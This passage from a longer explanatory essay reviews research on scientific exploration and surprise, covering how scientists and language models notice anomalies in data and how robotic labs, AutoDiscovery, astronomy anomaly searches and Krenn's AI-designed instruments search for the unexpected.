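Dunbar told Times Higher Education that the idea of accidental discovery had some truth in it but also "a large myth surrounding it", because laboratories have developed ways of dealing with the unexpected. A scientist may get a strange result by luck, but scientists routinely repeat such results with better controls.

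### The gorilla in the data

Dunbar observed scientists who mostly had predictions, so he could not show whether they would have found more without predictions. Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, tested this with students. They invented a dataset that gave the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each had taken on one day. A plot of steps against body mass index showed a gorilla waving. The researchers gave one group three hypotheses to test, for example that women who took more steps had a lower body mass index, and also asked for any other conclusions. They asked the other group only what it concluded from the data.

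The gorilla refers to a psychology experiment in which viewers count basketball passes in a film, and about half fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game. In Yanai and Lercher's version, 9 of the 14 students without hypotheses found the gorilla (64%), compared with 5 of the 19 who had hypotheses (26%).

Students without hypotheses were about 2.4 times as likely to find the gorilla as students with hypotheses. Yanai and Lercher describe them as almost five times more likely, but that figure is a ratio of odds, which were 9 to 5 for students without hypotheses and 5 to 14 for the others.

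The sample was also small. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau, of the University of Amsterdam, reanalysed the counts in *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, published on Bayesian Spectacles. They calculated that the data were about six times more likely if having a hypothesis makes people miss the gorilla than if it makes no difference. Someone who initially thought both possibilities equally likely should therefore be about 86% confident in the effect. Wagenmakers and Gronau found the effect plausible but called the evidence modest, and hoped for a larger experiment.

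In *The data-hypothesis relationship*, Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) object that nobody can explore data without some hypothesis, because even an open-ended search requires a method, and the choice of method depends on what one hopes to find. They also doubt that finding a gorilla resembles making a discovery, because scientific findings are not usually as easy to recognise as a gorilla. They add that a gorilla in health data is of no more scientific interest than a gorilla-shaped cloud is to a meteorologist.

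Felin and colleagues cite an experiment in which 83% of radiologists looking for lung nodules missed a gorilla added to the scans, although it was 48 times the size of a nodule. They argue that the radiologists would presumably have found it if asked to look for something unusual. What people see therefore depends on the question they have in mind, which can be as general as whether anything looks unusual.

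In their reply, *The data-hypothesis conversation*, Yanai and Lercher agree that explorers need background knowledge and some idea of what is normal. They reserve "hypothesis" for an idea that somebody sets out to test, and say that Felin and colleagues have stretched the term to cover almost any thought. Laura Franklin's distinction between background theory and a theory of the result leads to the same answer. Researchers can have a guiding question and still be exploring, so the objection does not show that all research tests hypotheses.

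Yanai and Lercher also give an example of theory following measurement, from the work of Denis Noble, one of their critics. In 1979 Hilary Brown, Dario DiFrancesco and Susan Noble reported an electric current in the heart that switched on in an unexpected way. They called it the "funny" current because they doubted where it came from. DiFrancesco later showed that a different class of channel carried it, and he and Denis Noble spent five years rebuilding the mathematical theory of heart rhythm.

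The objection about the gorilla itself is stronger. Yanai and Lercher reply that finding it only showed whether students had plotted the data, which many of those with hypotheses had not. But this means the experiment mainly showed that an assignment can stop people from taking an easy extra step. It is weaker evidence of whether they would recognise an unfamiliar pattern when they saw it.

### Three abilities

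Exploration requires at least three abilities: trying varied actions, noticing an anomaly, and deciding whether it is worth pursuing. Jocelyn Bell needed the last two when she noticed the "scruff" on her charts and kept investigating it. The students' experiment mostly tested whether they tried varied actions, the radiologists' scans tested whether they noticed an anomaly, and Dunbar's recordings show people deciding whether to pursue one. Researchers have tested language models far less on that last ability than on the other two.

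### Do language models notice what they did not expect?

The first models given the gorilla test failed differently from the students. In the February 2025 blog post *Your AI can't see gorillas*, chi-raag gave the data to ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only the open-ended instruction. Both models plotted steps against body mass index, then described averages and correlations without mentioning a gorilla.

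When chi-raag gave 4o an image of its own plot and told it to look again, it described an "artistic pattern". Claude eventually saw curves and bands in an uploaded image and concluded that the data were artificial, but neither model identified the gorilla. Other people pasted in the plot directly. In a forum discussion titled *Are LLMs able to notice the “gorilla in the data”?*, one user reported that Claude saw Baby Yoda, while ChatGPT described a gorilla after a user asked about the "cartoonish figure". These were single conversations with models now long out of date, but they show that a model can make a revealing plot without recognizing what it shows.

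*Does visualization help AI understand data?* (Li, Sun and Wattenberg, 2025) found that GPT 4.1 and Claude 3.5 described synthetic datasets more accurately when given a scatterplot as well as the numbers. The comparisons included a blank chart and a chart of the wrong data.

A larger test, called bluffbench, measures whether models describe a plot correctly when it contradicts what they expect. *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see* (Couch, 2025) describes 11 cases based on altered versions of well-known datasets. In one, cars with more powerful engines travelled further on a gallon of fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 plotted the altered data but reported the usual relationship, that fuel efficiency falls as power rises.

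The models can usually read plots correctly, so poor vision does not explain such mistakes. According to Posit, the data-analysis software company behind the test, three models scored between 85% and 100% on plots whose variables had neutral names such as x and y. Giving a model time to reason did not help much, nor did having a second model describe the plot to it in words. When the developers wrote the start of a correct answer for the model, it contradicted that start in the rest of its answer.

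Newer models do much better. Couch and Altman (2026), in *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots*, list the models that set a new record on the altered datasets:

| Model | Released | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33% |
| Gemma 4 26B | March 2026 | 39% |
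| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 73% |

Fable 5 may be better at this than its score suggests. In most of the cases it failed, a safety filter misclassified the request as being about biology and passed it to an older model. Couch and Altman expect that a human data scientist would score close to 100%, but they did not measure this.

The test is also easier than real exploration, because the model has to describe its one plot immediately. In real work, an agent might make the revealing plot after hundreds of other steps, with nobody asking about it. Posit (2026) therefore hid oddities in datasets and asked models to do a more open-ended analysis. In one dataset, from a medical study, somebody has filled in the cholesterol values from one site with estimates. In July 2026 the company reported that leading models mostly missed such problems. Posit builds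 an assistant that works in small steps under human supervision, so the result favors its product, but its test is closer to real exploration.

### Do language models try enough different things?

Researchers have studied how people and language models explore mostly with games and simple choices. In these studies, "exploration" means trying options to learn about them, and "exploitation" means using the best option found so far. This kind of exploration is narrower than exploratory research, because the experimenters have already fixed the options and usually the goal.

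In Little Alchemy 2, one of the more open-ended games, players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two elements at a time to make new ones. The game has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs (about 1.3%) produce anything. Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, compared four models with records from 29,493 human players. Over 500 turns, two versions of Llama 3.1 found an average of 9 and 25 elements, GPT-4o found 35, and o1, an early reasoning model, found 177. People averaged 42 in their first 500 turns.

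The human players could stop at any time, and most stopped early. They played about 159 turns on average and found 51 elements, or about one every three turns. The reasoning model found one every 2.8 turns. Much of its lead therefore came from playing longer, although keeping up that pace is impressive because new elements become harder to find. Its training data may also have included some of the game's recipes.

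Pan and colleagues looked for two strategies behind the players' choices. The first is to use elements that one has rarely tried, which they measured with this formula:

U = √(log T / (t + 1))

T is the number of turns so far and t is how often the player has used the element. After 100 turns, an element the player has never used scores about 2.1, and one used 24 times scores about 0.4. The second strategy, which they call empowerment, is to make elements that will be useful later. For example, "human" can lead to 83 new elements and "alien" to one. To estimate the empowerment of a pair of elements, they multiplied the chance that the pair would combine by the average usefulness of what it might produce.

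People used both strategies, but the three weaker models hardly used empowerment. Raising the models' temperature, which makes their choices more random, led them to try more new pairs but did not make them better at choosing useful ones. In the larger Llama model, Pan and colleagues found a signal for rarely used elements in layer 2 and one for empowerment only in layer 72. They suggest that the model had largely made its choice before processing future usefulness. The reasoning model used empowerment even more than people did, so even in early 2025 not all language models had this weakness.

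Knowing what the options mean can help a lot in such games. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) found that models were useful for suggesting candidates from a large set of meaningful options. The models did worse than a simple linear regression at using data already collected to choose the best option.

In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed this advantage. Their agents move around a grid and learn what a square contains only by stepping on it. Some squares hold tasks with arbitrary names, such as YK2A, and an agent can complete certain tasks only after others. It succeeds if it completes a final task within a limited number of steps.

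The researchers counted moves that no sensible strategy would include. A move is an error if it brings the agent no closer to any unexplored square or task it could usefully visit. An agent could still wander back and forth between two such targets, always getting closer to one of them, so the researchers also calculated a score for the path since it last made progress:

S = c + e + n

Here c is the number of loops in the path, e counts each crossing of a connection after the second, and n counts each visit to a square after the second. A move that raises S is also an error. If an agent goes from one square to its neighbour, back, and to the neighbour again, the third crossing raises e from 0 to 1.

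Across 13 models, exploration errors predicted success very well (R² = 0.947 on a logarithmic scale), while exploitation errors hardly predicted it (R² = 0.006). The design partly explains this, because an agent can't complete a task it hasn't found. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the models that succeeded every time, but they explored differently. In the second half of a game, Gemini stepped into unexplored squares more often than Claude did. In one example, Claude returned through familiar squares although an unexplored route was just as short. Both did equally well on the assigned task, but only Gemini's route could have revealed something it hadn't been asked to find.

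The study compares models only with one another, not with people. It also found that models explored better when the software around them kept a record of the map and tasks. Records also helped in *MNIST-PRO* (2026), where agents search a picture of a handwritten digit bit by bit. On the easier level, Gemini 3.1 Pro covered 58% when it could look back at everything it had seen, and 72% when it had a map but no earlier images. Claude Fable 5 searched most thoroughly, covering 77% to 82% with few repeat visits. With a map on the harder level, GPT-5.6 Terra made 61 moves, 46% of them to places it had already visited. How well an agent explores can therefore depend on its memory aids as well as the model.

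Other studies from 2026 show agents settling on an option too soon. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), simple programs that explored first and then used what they had found beat the language models on every task. When Qwen2.5-7B was looking for the highest point on a curve, it often found a small peak early and spent most of its remaining turns nearby. Qwen2.5-7B is small and fairly old, so this example is a poor guide to what the best models do.

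*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) had agents pass work to one of two partners in each of 50 rounds. One partner was better than the other. A standard algorithm that favours options it has rarely tried soon came to prefer the better partner. The language models usually committed to one partner within a few rounds, and in many of the 30 runs they chose the worse one and never reconsidered. Agents have shown the same habit in research projects lasting a week.

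Training may make this worse. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) put agents in an environment with no task and measured how many of its important features they found. This is closer to exploratory research than a game with a goal is. Qwen3-4B, a small model, found an average of 28.5% of the features, but only 18.8% after reinforcement learning that rewarded it for completing tasks. Larger models might lose less, but developers train many agents this way, so the result is a reason to test exploration separately.

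### Deciding whether a surprise is worth pursuing

Dunbar also tested this third ability by giving students a simulated genetics problem in which the results contradicted their first hypothesis. According to Global Cognition, some students kept testing that hypothesis, while others switched to trying to explain the surprising results. Those who switched tended to find the correct answer. But the students chose their own strategies, so those who switched may have already been better at the task.

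None of the studies of language models described here isolates this ability. In the 2025 gorilla test, ChatGPT 4o noticed a strange pattern and offered to redraw the plot, and Claude asked whether the user wanted to investigate how the pattern arose. Chatbots often hand decisions back to the user, so these responses reveal little about what an agent working alone would do. In Posit's test, a model can fail either by missing the oddity or by noticing and ignoring it.

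A better test would point out the anomalies and give the model enough time or money to follow up only some of them. Some would be faults and others real effects, as in the laboratories that Dunbar recorded. Of the 223 surprises there, 51 recurred and led to a theoretical explanation, but many came from faulty experiments, so a scientist would have been wrong to dismiss them all or to change the theory after each one.

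## Machines built to explore data, materials and instrument designs

Choosing which results to follow up is easier to automate when each result can be given a numerical score. Engineers have tried several such scores in machines that search existing data, run experiments or design instruments. People still choose part of each search in advance, such as the dataset, the chemicals or the list of components, and this limits what the machine can find.

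### Putting a number on surprise

One such number is Bayesian surprise, the size of the change in belief that an observation causes. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, describe it as the divergence from the beliefs held after the observation (the posterior) to those held before it (the prior). For a claim that is either true or false, the formula is:

D(posterior || prior) = q log₂(q / p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q) / (1 − p))

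Here p is the probability a person assigns to the claim before the observation, q is the probability they assign afterwards, and the result is in bits. If belief in a claim rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the first term is 0.9 × log₂(4.5), or about 1.95, and the second is 0.1 × log₂(0.125), or −0.3, so the surprise is about 1.65 bits. A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 gives only 0.03 bits, and if the observation leaves the belief unchanged, the surprise is zero.

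Shannon surprisal instead measures how improbable an observation was. Any particular sequence of 20 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about one in a million and a surprisal of 20 bits. But someone already certain that the coin is fair learns nothing about it from the sequence, so the Bayesian surprise is zero. Random noise is therefore less likely to score highly on Bayesian surprise, as long as the observer recognises it as noise.

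AI researchers have also given game-playing programs a reward called curiosity, which a program earns by taking actions whose results it predicts badly. Krenn and Champion report that programs with this reward can play many computer games without using the game's score. But such a program can get stuck in front of a television showing random static, because it never learns to predict the next image.

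### Searching a dataset without a question

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, used Bayesian surprise to guide a system that receives a dataset and a description of it, but no research question. The system, AutoDiscovery, consists of several agents that run on the language model GPT-4o. Each round has five steps:

1. The model proposes an analysis and a hypothesis about what it will show.
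2. Without seeing any results, the model says several times whether the hypothesis is true.
3. The agents write and run the code, with up to six attempts to get it working, and check the analysis.
4. The model answers the same question several more times, now with the results in its prompt.
5. The system compares the two sets of answers and chooses which earlier result to build on next.

The model's "belief" is an estimate based on how often it answers "true". The system starts from a Beta(1, 1) distribution, which treats every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and updates it as if each answer were a coin toss. Suppose the model gives ten answers before the analysis, two of them "true", and ten afterwards, nine of them "true". The prior is then Beta(3, 9), with an average of 0.25, and the posterior is Beta(12, 10), with an average of about 0.55. The posterior average is well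 below 0.9 because the system adds the second set of answers to the first.

Agarwal and colleagues define Bayesian surprise as the divergence between these two distributions, but the search uses a simpler reward. A hypothesis scores 1 if the average belief crosses 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so a small change that crosses 0.5 scores higher than a large change that doesn't. If the model in the example had said "true" only seven times afterwards, the average would have been 0.45 and the hypothesis would have scored 0.

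The system arranges its hypotheses in a tree, in which each new one builds on the results along its branch. To decide which branch to extend, it calculates:

score = s / N + C √(2 ln M / N)

N is the number of visits to the branch, s is the number of surprises there, M is the number of visits to its parent, and C sets how strongly the search favours branches it has rarely visited. If C is 1 and the parent has had 25 visits, a branch with 8 surprises in 20 visits scores 0.97, while one with 1 surprise in 5 visits scores 1.33. The search goes to the second branch, although its rate of surprises so far is half that of the first.

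Agarwal and colleagues ran the system on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with a limit of 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods, including one that always followed the best branch so far. It did best on 17 of the 21 datasets.

They also asked people with master's degrees or doctorates in science and engineering to rate 1,620 hypotheses from four of the datasets, with three people rating each hypothesis. Some hypotheses came from searches that used Bayesian surprise, and others from searches that asked the model whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful.

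| What the search rewarded | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 67% | 73% | 79% |
| The model calling it surprising | 11% | 76% | 80% |
| The model calling it interesting | 15% | 74% | 78% |
| The model calling it useful | 21% | 73% | 78% |

The difference in the first column is large, and it held whether or not the raters knew the subject well. Among those most familiar with it, the figures were 62% for Bayesian surprise and 8% for asking the model directly. The shift in the model's beliefs therefore predicted what would surprise people much better than its direct answers did. But people found the surprising hypotheses no more interesting or useful than the rest. Agarwal and colleagues suggest this is because interest and usefulness are too subjective to measure well. Another possibility is that surprise adds little to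 either.

AutoDiscovery is hard to classify by the usual definitions. Each round tests a stated hypothesis, but the run as a whole is exploratory because nobody has told the system what to look for. But it can explore only the dataset it receives. Its instructions limit it to quantities it can derive from the columns provided, and it cannot request new measurements.

### When a surprise is only an error

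A high score means that the result changed the answers of one model, GPT-4o. The model might change its answers after being given a result that specialists have known for decades, or might already be right about one that would surprise them. Agarwal and colleagues accept this as a simplification and say they aim to extend the model's own knowledge. Many of the datasets also come from published studies, whose main findings may have been in the model's training data and would then score low.

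Chance is another problem, as it is when physicists scan many places for a new particle. Of 500 false hypotheses, about 25 would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. A small or noisy dataset can also fail to show a real relationship. This could explain some of AutoDiscovery's surprises, more of which came from data failing to support a hypothesis the model had rated likely than from data supporting one it had rated unlikely.

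Mistakes in the data may do the most harm, because they can produce large and consistent surprises. For example, analyses that included the estimated cholesterol values in Posit's test might contradict a model's predictions, and a search that rewards surprise would then run more analyses like them. Two people who checked 175 of AutoDiscovery's experiments found that about 98% were valid and correctly carried out, but they checked the analyses and the code, and a correct analysis can still describe a fault in the data.

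### Looking for oddities in the sky

Astronomers have the same problem with their telescopes. Norris started the Widefield ouTlier Finder (WTF) project to look for the unexpected in EMU, a survey of three-quarters of the sky with the Australian telescope ASKAP. He expected the survey to detect about 70 million galaxies, at a time when astronomers knew of only 2.5 million radio sources.

Norris planned to search for new kinds of object in two ways. In the catalogue, software would plot the objects by properties such as their brightness and the ratio of their infrared to their radio emission. Stars, galaxies and quasars form clusters in such a plot, so a cluster elsewhere might be something new. In the images, software would look for unusual shapes. Norris gave the example of a ring several arcminutes across whose signal in any one pixel was half as strong as the noise. Nobody would see it,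 but a program that added up the signal around every possible circle could find it easily.

To find new phenomena, such as dark energy, he proposed that astronomers simulate the sky from everything they currently know, apply the telescope's limitations to the simulation, and compare the result statistically with the real observations. Any difference could come from a new phenomenon or from an error in the data or the simulation.

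Norris warned that any method for finding unexpected objects will probably find unexpected artefacts too. He doubted that anybody would know ASKAP as well as Jocelyn Bell had known her telescope, so astronomers would have to find the strange effects in the data first and trace their causes later.

In an early trial, Norris's team hid simulated discoveries in real and artificial data and invited machine learning groups to find them. The trial went badly. Norris thought the main reason was that "discovering the unexpected is harder than expected", but the groups also struggled with astronomers' file formats and the project had too few people.

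Astronomers found EMU's best-known surprise by eye. In 2019 Anna Kapińska was looking through images from the pilot survey when she noticed a faint ring of radio emission that matched no known type of object. Her colleagues soon found more, and the team named them odd radio circles. The pilot covered a small enough part of the sky for people to look through the images.

Software has since done better on archives of ordinary images. David O'Ryan and Pablo Gómez of the European Space Agency trained a program to pick out unusual objects and ran it on nearly 100 million small images from the Hubble Space Telescope's archive, which took two and a half days. They then checked the highest-ranked candidates themselves to decide what the objects were, and reported more than 1,300 anomalies, over 800 of them new to the scientific literature. Most were rare examples of known types, such as merging galaxies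 and gravitational lenses, but a few dozen fitted no category.

### Adam and Eve

A robotic laboratory can make new measurements, so it depends less on data that others chose to collect. King, who helped build two of the first such laboratories, Adam and Eve, traces two traditions to them. Adam was designed to test hypotheses, and Eve to search.

Adam investigated what yeast genes do. It stored its background knowledge and a set of competing hypotheses as logical statements. It chose experiments that would distinguish between the hypotheses, ran them by growing yeast, and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own through such cycles.

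The ideal choice of experiment for a machine like Adam depends on what it will cost to settle the question:

V(H) = min over e of [c(e) + Σ P(o | e, H) V(H after o)]

V(H) is the expected cost of reducing the current set of hypotheses H to one, c(e) is the cost of experiment e, and the sum is over the possible outcomes o. Suppose one of eight equally likely genes causes an effect, and every experiment costs the same. Testing one gene at a time takes about 4.4 experiments on average to identify it, while experiments that each rule out half the remaining genes always take three. Real problems are too large to solve exactly, so machines use approximations. In early tests, the robot's choices were competitive with people's and much more efficient than choosing at random or always picking the cheapest experiment.

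Eve worked on early-stage drug discovery. It tested compounds, used the results to predict which others might work, and tested those next. It could do this without a hypothesis about why a compound worked. King considers this cycle the origin of today's self-driving laboratories.

Eve has also produced surprises while testing hypotheses. In 2022 researchers used it to check claims from the breast cancer literature, with two teams and different cell lines. They found significant evidence that 43 claims were repeatable and that 22 were reproducible or robust, and they also made two serendipitous findings.

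People decided in advance which kinds of experiment each robot could do. Adam chose among experiments on how yeast grows with different nutrients, and Eve chose compounds and test conditions. Neither could have decided that something else was more interesting to measure.

### Searching for the best result or for a better map

Most self-driving laboratories use Bayesian optimisation. Software fits a statistical model to the results so far, and the model predicts the outcome of each untried experiment and how uncertain that prediction is. The software then chooses experiments by balancing good predicted results against high uncertainty. King distinguishes this from active learning, in which the software chooses whatever experiment will most improve the model. An experiment in a region where predictions are uncertain may improve the model a great deal even if nobody expects a useful product.

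King's example of active learning is BATCHIE (2025), a system for testing combinations of drugs. Its purpose was to learn how 16 cell lines respond to combinations of 206 drugs rather than to find the best combination. It made useful predictions after observing about 4% of the possible experiments.

Chemists have used this approach less. *The rise of automated curiosity-driven discoveries in chemistry* (Bustillo, Laino and Rodrigues, 2023) reports that most machine learning tools in the field prioritize the experiments most likely to succeed. The exceptions reward novelty in different ways. One program began with ten random versions of a reaction, then spent ten rounds on whichever version had the most uncertain prediction, regardless of the predicted yield. It then started looking for high yields. Another program compared the spectrum of each product with those of the starting materials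 and treated a large difference as a sign of something new. It helped chemists discover a group of cobalt compounds.

Choosing experiments at random can also lead to discoveries. Chemists led by David MacMillan tested many random combinations of reagents and came across a new reaction that is useful for making drugs. Researchers therefore have to compare a curiosity-driven machine with one that chooses at random, and few studies have made that comparison as carefully as one on oil droplets.

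### A curious robot and a warm room

*A curious formulation robot enables the discovery of a novel protocell behavior* (Grizou, Points and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot built to study oil droplets in water, which can swim and divide rather like simple cells. The robot mixed four oils in varying proportions, put droplets of the mixture in a dish and filmed them for 90 seconds. Software then counted the droplets and measured their average speed.

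The robot chose a new random target before each experiment instead of pursuing a fixed one, such as the fastest droplet. Its algorithm picked a combination of speed and number of droplets, used the earlier results to predict which recipe would come closest, and tried that recipe. Many of the targets were physically impossible, but trying to reach them produced more variety than random recipes did. Grizou and colleagues compare this to learning golf by aiming at random places on the course, instead of contracting muscles at random and seeing where the ball goes.

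They gave both methods 1,000 experiments and repeated each run three times. At 27°C the curious algorithm covered about 73% of the range of possible behaviour, compared with 22% for random recipes. It had overtaken the full random run after only 128 experiments. The abstract claims "an order of magnitude more variety", but by this measure the gain was a factor of 3.3. The larger figure fits the number of experiments with droplets faster than 3 mm per second:

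| Method | Fast droplets at 22.6°C | Fast droplets at 27.0°C |
|---|---|---|
| Curious algorithm | 93 | 395 |
| Random recipes | 19 | 29 |

The robot's best-known discovery, the effect of temperature, began with a failure to reproduce a result. In the first set of runs, the first two repeats produced droplets faster than 5 mm per second, but the third did not. The researchers checked the chemicals, the robot and the tracking software, and concluded that the room temperature had probably changed. Neither they nor anyone in earlier work on these droplets had controlled or recorded it.

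They then ran both algorithms at two temperatures about 4°C apart (see table). The temperature difference clearly affected the curious algorithm's results (P = 0.005) but had no significant effect on the random algorithm's (P = 0.22). This is good evidence that the researchers would have missed the effect with random recipes, though there were only three runs of each kind. At the lower temperature, the results of the two methods also did not differ significantly.

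Later experiments showed that the droplets go through six stages of motion, which come earlier when the room is warmer. The droplets' behaviour depended on temperature so reliably that the researchers could estimate the room's temperature from it, usually to within about a degree.

The robot was far better than chance at trying varied actions, but it was the researchers who noticed the anomaly and decided to pursue it. They also had to look beyond the robot's data, because the robot neither controlled nor measured temperature. If it had been running unattended, it would have recorded a third set of slower droplets and continued its experiments.

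### New materials, or old ones misread?

A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, made inorganic materials from powders. Its software took targets from computer predictions of stable compounds, drew on the literature for recipes, and used X-ray measurements to judge whether each attempt had worked. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days.

A group that included the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop examined A-Lab's data and concluded in 2024 that it had discovered no new materials. They argued that the automatic analysis of X-ray patterns was unreliable. They also thought that about two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably known materials. The predictions placed each element in its own fixed position in the crystal, but in many real compounds two elements share the same positions at random. A known compound with this kind of disorder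 can therefore be mistaken for a new, ordered one.

The critics disputed the claim that the robot had correctly identified the solids it made, though they accepted that it had mixed and heated the powders and produced solids. A discovery depends on that identification. A-Lab also shows that new products need not come from exploration, because it was trying to make compounds from a list.

### What the laboratories of 2026 can do

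Newer systems need less help from people to set up and correct their experiments. King describes a 2026 system of "Chemputer" agents that extract the procedure for a reaction from the literature, translate it into a language for chemical robots, identify steps that the equipment cannot perform, and revise the instructions. The robot then carries out the reaction and checks the product. AutoLabs, another 2026 system, detects and corrects some of its own errors in chemical experiments. Detecting errors matters for exploration because a machine that cannot tell a faulty experiment from a real effect will follow up on errors as if they were discoveries.

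Language models have also made the choice of question more flexible. Robin, a system that biologists described in 2026, searches the literature, proposes hypotheses and experiments, interprets the results and revises the hypotheses. People carry out the experiments because Robin has no laboratory.

King grades autonomy from 0 to 5. Most self-driving laboratories are at level 3, where people still set the question and the range of possible experiments. A level 5 system would identify important problems and create new concepts and experimental methods, and King knows of no system that does this.

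### Designing the instrument itself

If many discoveries come from new instruments, a machine that could invent new instruments might matter more than one that uses existing ones well. The physicist Mario Krenn has worked on such machines for about a decade, starting with table-top experiments on light.

Krenn's early program MELVIN combined standard optical parts and calculated what each arrangement would do. Scientific American describes a run in which it had two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions. The properties of entangled particles are linked even when the particles are far apart. Krenn expected at most nine dimensions from combining the crystals, but one solution had many more. He eventually worked out that the program had found a new use, one he had not thought of, for a technique that other physicists had developed in 1991 and 1994.

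A later program, PyTheus, represents an experiment as a graph, a network of points and lines. It starts with a very general graph and adjusts it until the predicted output matches the quantum state the physicists want. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* describes how Krenn's student Sören Arlt used PyTheus to design an experiment for entanglement swapping, which links two particles that have never interacted. The design was simpler than the one Anton Zeilinger and colleagues had published in 1993, and looked so different that Krenn was convinced it was wrong. In December 2024, a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported that they had built the experiment and it worked.

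Krenn and Champion say that laboratories have carried out numerous experiments designed by such programs. Others exist only as designs. Physics World reports that an AI system produced general rules for building six classes of quantum experiment. Four of the rules matched known solutions and two were new, but the researchers had checked the new ones only by simulation.

### Better detectors for gravitational waves

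The largest instruments designed this way are successors to LIGO. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) started from the possible arrangements of lasers, mirrors and beamsplitters, which divide a beam of light in two. Ten components can be arranged in more than 100 million ways, each with its own continuous settings.

A computer cannot easily search such a list one arrangement at a time, so Krenn and colleagues created a template, a grid of beamsplitters with mirrors around each one. Making a mirror completely transparent effectively removes it, so the software can turn one arrangement into another by gradually changing numbers. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 of these numbers, including laser power and the distances between parts.

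The software simulated each design and scored it on sensitivity over a chosen range of frequencies, with penalties for light strong enough to damage the parts. It kept a pool of designs, improved thousands of them in parallel and removed components that made no difference. The search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time. When the researchers checked sensitivity at too few frequencies, the software produced detectors that worked well only at those frequencies, so the researchers checked 100 of them.

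For a fair comparison, they first had a computer find the best settings for Voyager, an upgrade of LIGO that people had already designed. More than 50 designs still beat it, so each had to have a better arrangement, not just better settings.

| What the detector is for | Frequencies | Greatest gain in sensitivity over the improved Voyager |
|---|---|---|
| General use | 20–5,000 Hz | 4.2 times |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 Hz | 2.2 times |
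| Exploding stars | 200–1,000 Hz | 4.0 times |
| The aftermath of neutron star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 5.3 times |

A detector that is twice as sensitive can pick up the same event from twice as far away, so it covers eight times the volume of space. The best design for neutron star mergers was 4.1 times as sensitive on average, which would multiply the number of detectable events by almost 70.

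Nobody has reported building any of these detectors, and the gains may shrink in practice. The figures in the table leave out thermal noise, the tiny jitter of warm mirrors. The researchers calculated this noise for three simplified designs and found it unacceptably high in those with very short cavities, which they had to redesign with longer ones. The general-purpose detector would still need better mirror coatings to achieve its full gain at low frequencies. Rana Adhikari, one of the designers, gave Quanta Magazine a much smaller estimate for the existing LIGO. He thought it would have been 10% to 15% more sensitive if its builders had known the software's ideas.

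It is also unclear how well anyone understands the designs. Krenn and colleagues explain three of them in detail, and Adhikari's team recognised in one a method for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had proposed decades earlier. But Krenn and Champion write that after half a year of analysis the researchers, who could calculate that the designs worked, still did not understand the overall idea behind them.

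### What nobody has automated

Krenn and colleagues expect their method to work wherever there is a huge range of possible designs, a fast and reliable simulator, and a clearly defined goal. These conditions exclude many instruments of the past. A simulator contains only the physics programmed into it, so one built in 1894 could not have shown that a discharge tube gives off X-rays. A simulator can help design a detector for a known kind of signal, and the finished detector may pick up something else. Adhikari hopes to find "the wild new astrophysical thing no one has imagined", but the software was rewarded for sensitivity to sources physicists had already thought of.

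King notes in his survey that "relatively little research" has dealt directly with inventing experiments. He distinguishes this from choosing the next experiment on a list and from experimental design, in which scientists already know what they will change and measure and decide matters such as controls and repetitions. Current systems mostly recombine procedures from their instructions or training data. King considers inventing new apparatus the most advanced form of the problem, and gives the telescope, the microscope and PCR as examples.

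Krenn's programs are a limited exception to King's judgement. They invent arrangements of known parts for purposes that people have chosen, and people then have to build them. Many of the most useful tools of the last century were cheap to prototype, so money may be less of an obstacle than getting something new to work. King also defines the problem as finding an experiment to test an existing hypothesis, which leaves out exploration such as Huggins pointing a spectroscope at a nebula without needing a hypothesis.

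Krenn and Champion list ten questions they think philosophers and scientists must answer before machines can do science independently. Six are about what drives or characterises good research: motivation, curiosity, surprise, interest, creativity and novelty. For most of these, they want a definition that a computer could calculate and that would apply to both people and machines. The other four are about what scientific understanding is, how machines could teach people what they find, whether the philosophy of science can be automated, and what people would still do.

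Surprise already has such a definition, called Bayesian surprise, but IBM found that it was not enough even for cooking. Its program Chef Watson used it to find unusual recipes, along with a separate score for how pleasant they would taste, since a surprising dish can be disgusting. Nobody has a good equivalent of the pleasantness score for science. Krenn's group asked more than 100 leaders of research groups at the Max Planck Society to rate ideas written by AI, but even with over 4,000 ratings, the group still cannot explain what makes an idea interesting.

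## What benchmarks for AI research agents measure

Most benchmark designers do not have to define an interesting idea, because they choose the question themselves. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, give a formal statement that fits many such tests. An agent has a set X of possible experiments and a limited budget for running them. When it runs an experiment x, it sees an outcome y that depends on a hidden mechanism, f*. It can also propose hypotheses from a space H, in which each hypothesis is a program that predicts the outcome of any experiment. At the end it submits one hypothesis, ĥ, and the objective is to:

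minimise E[δ(ĥ, f*)]

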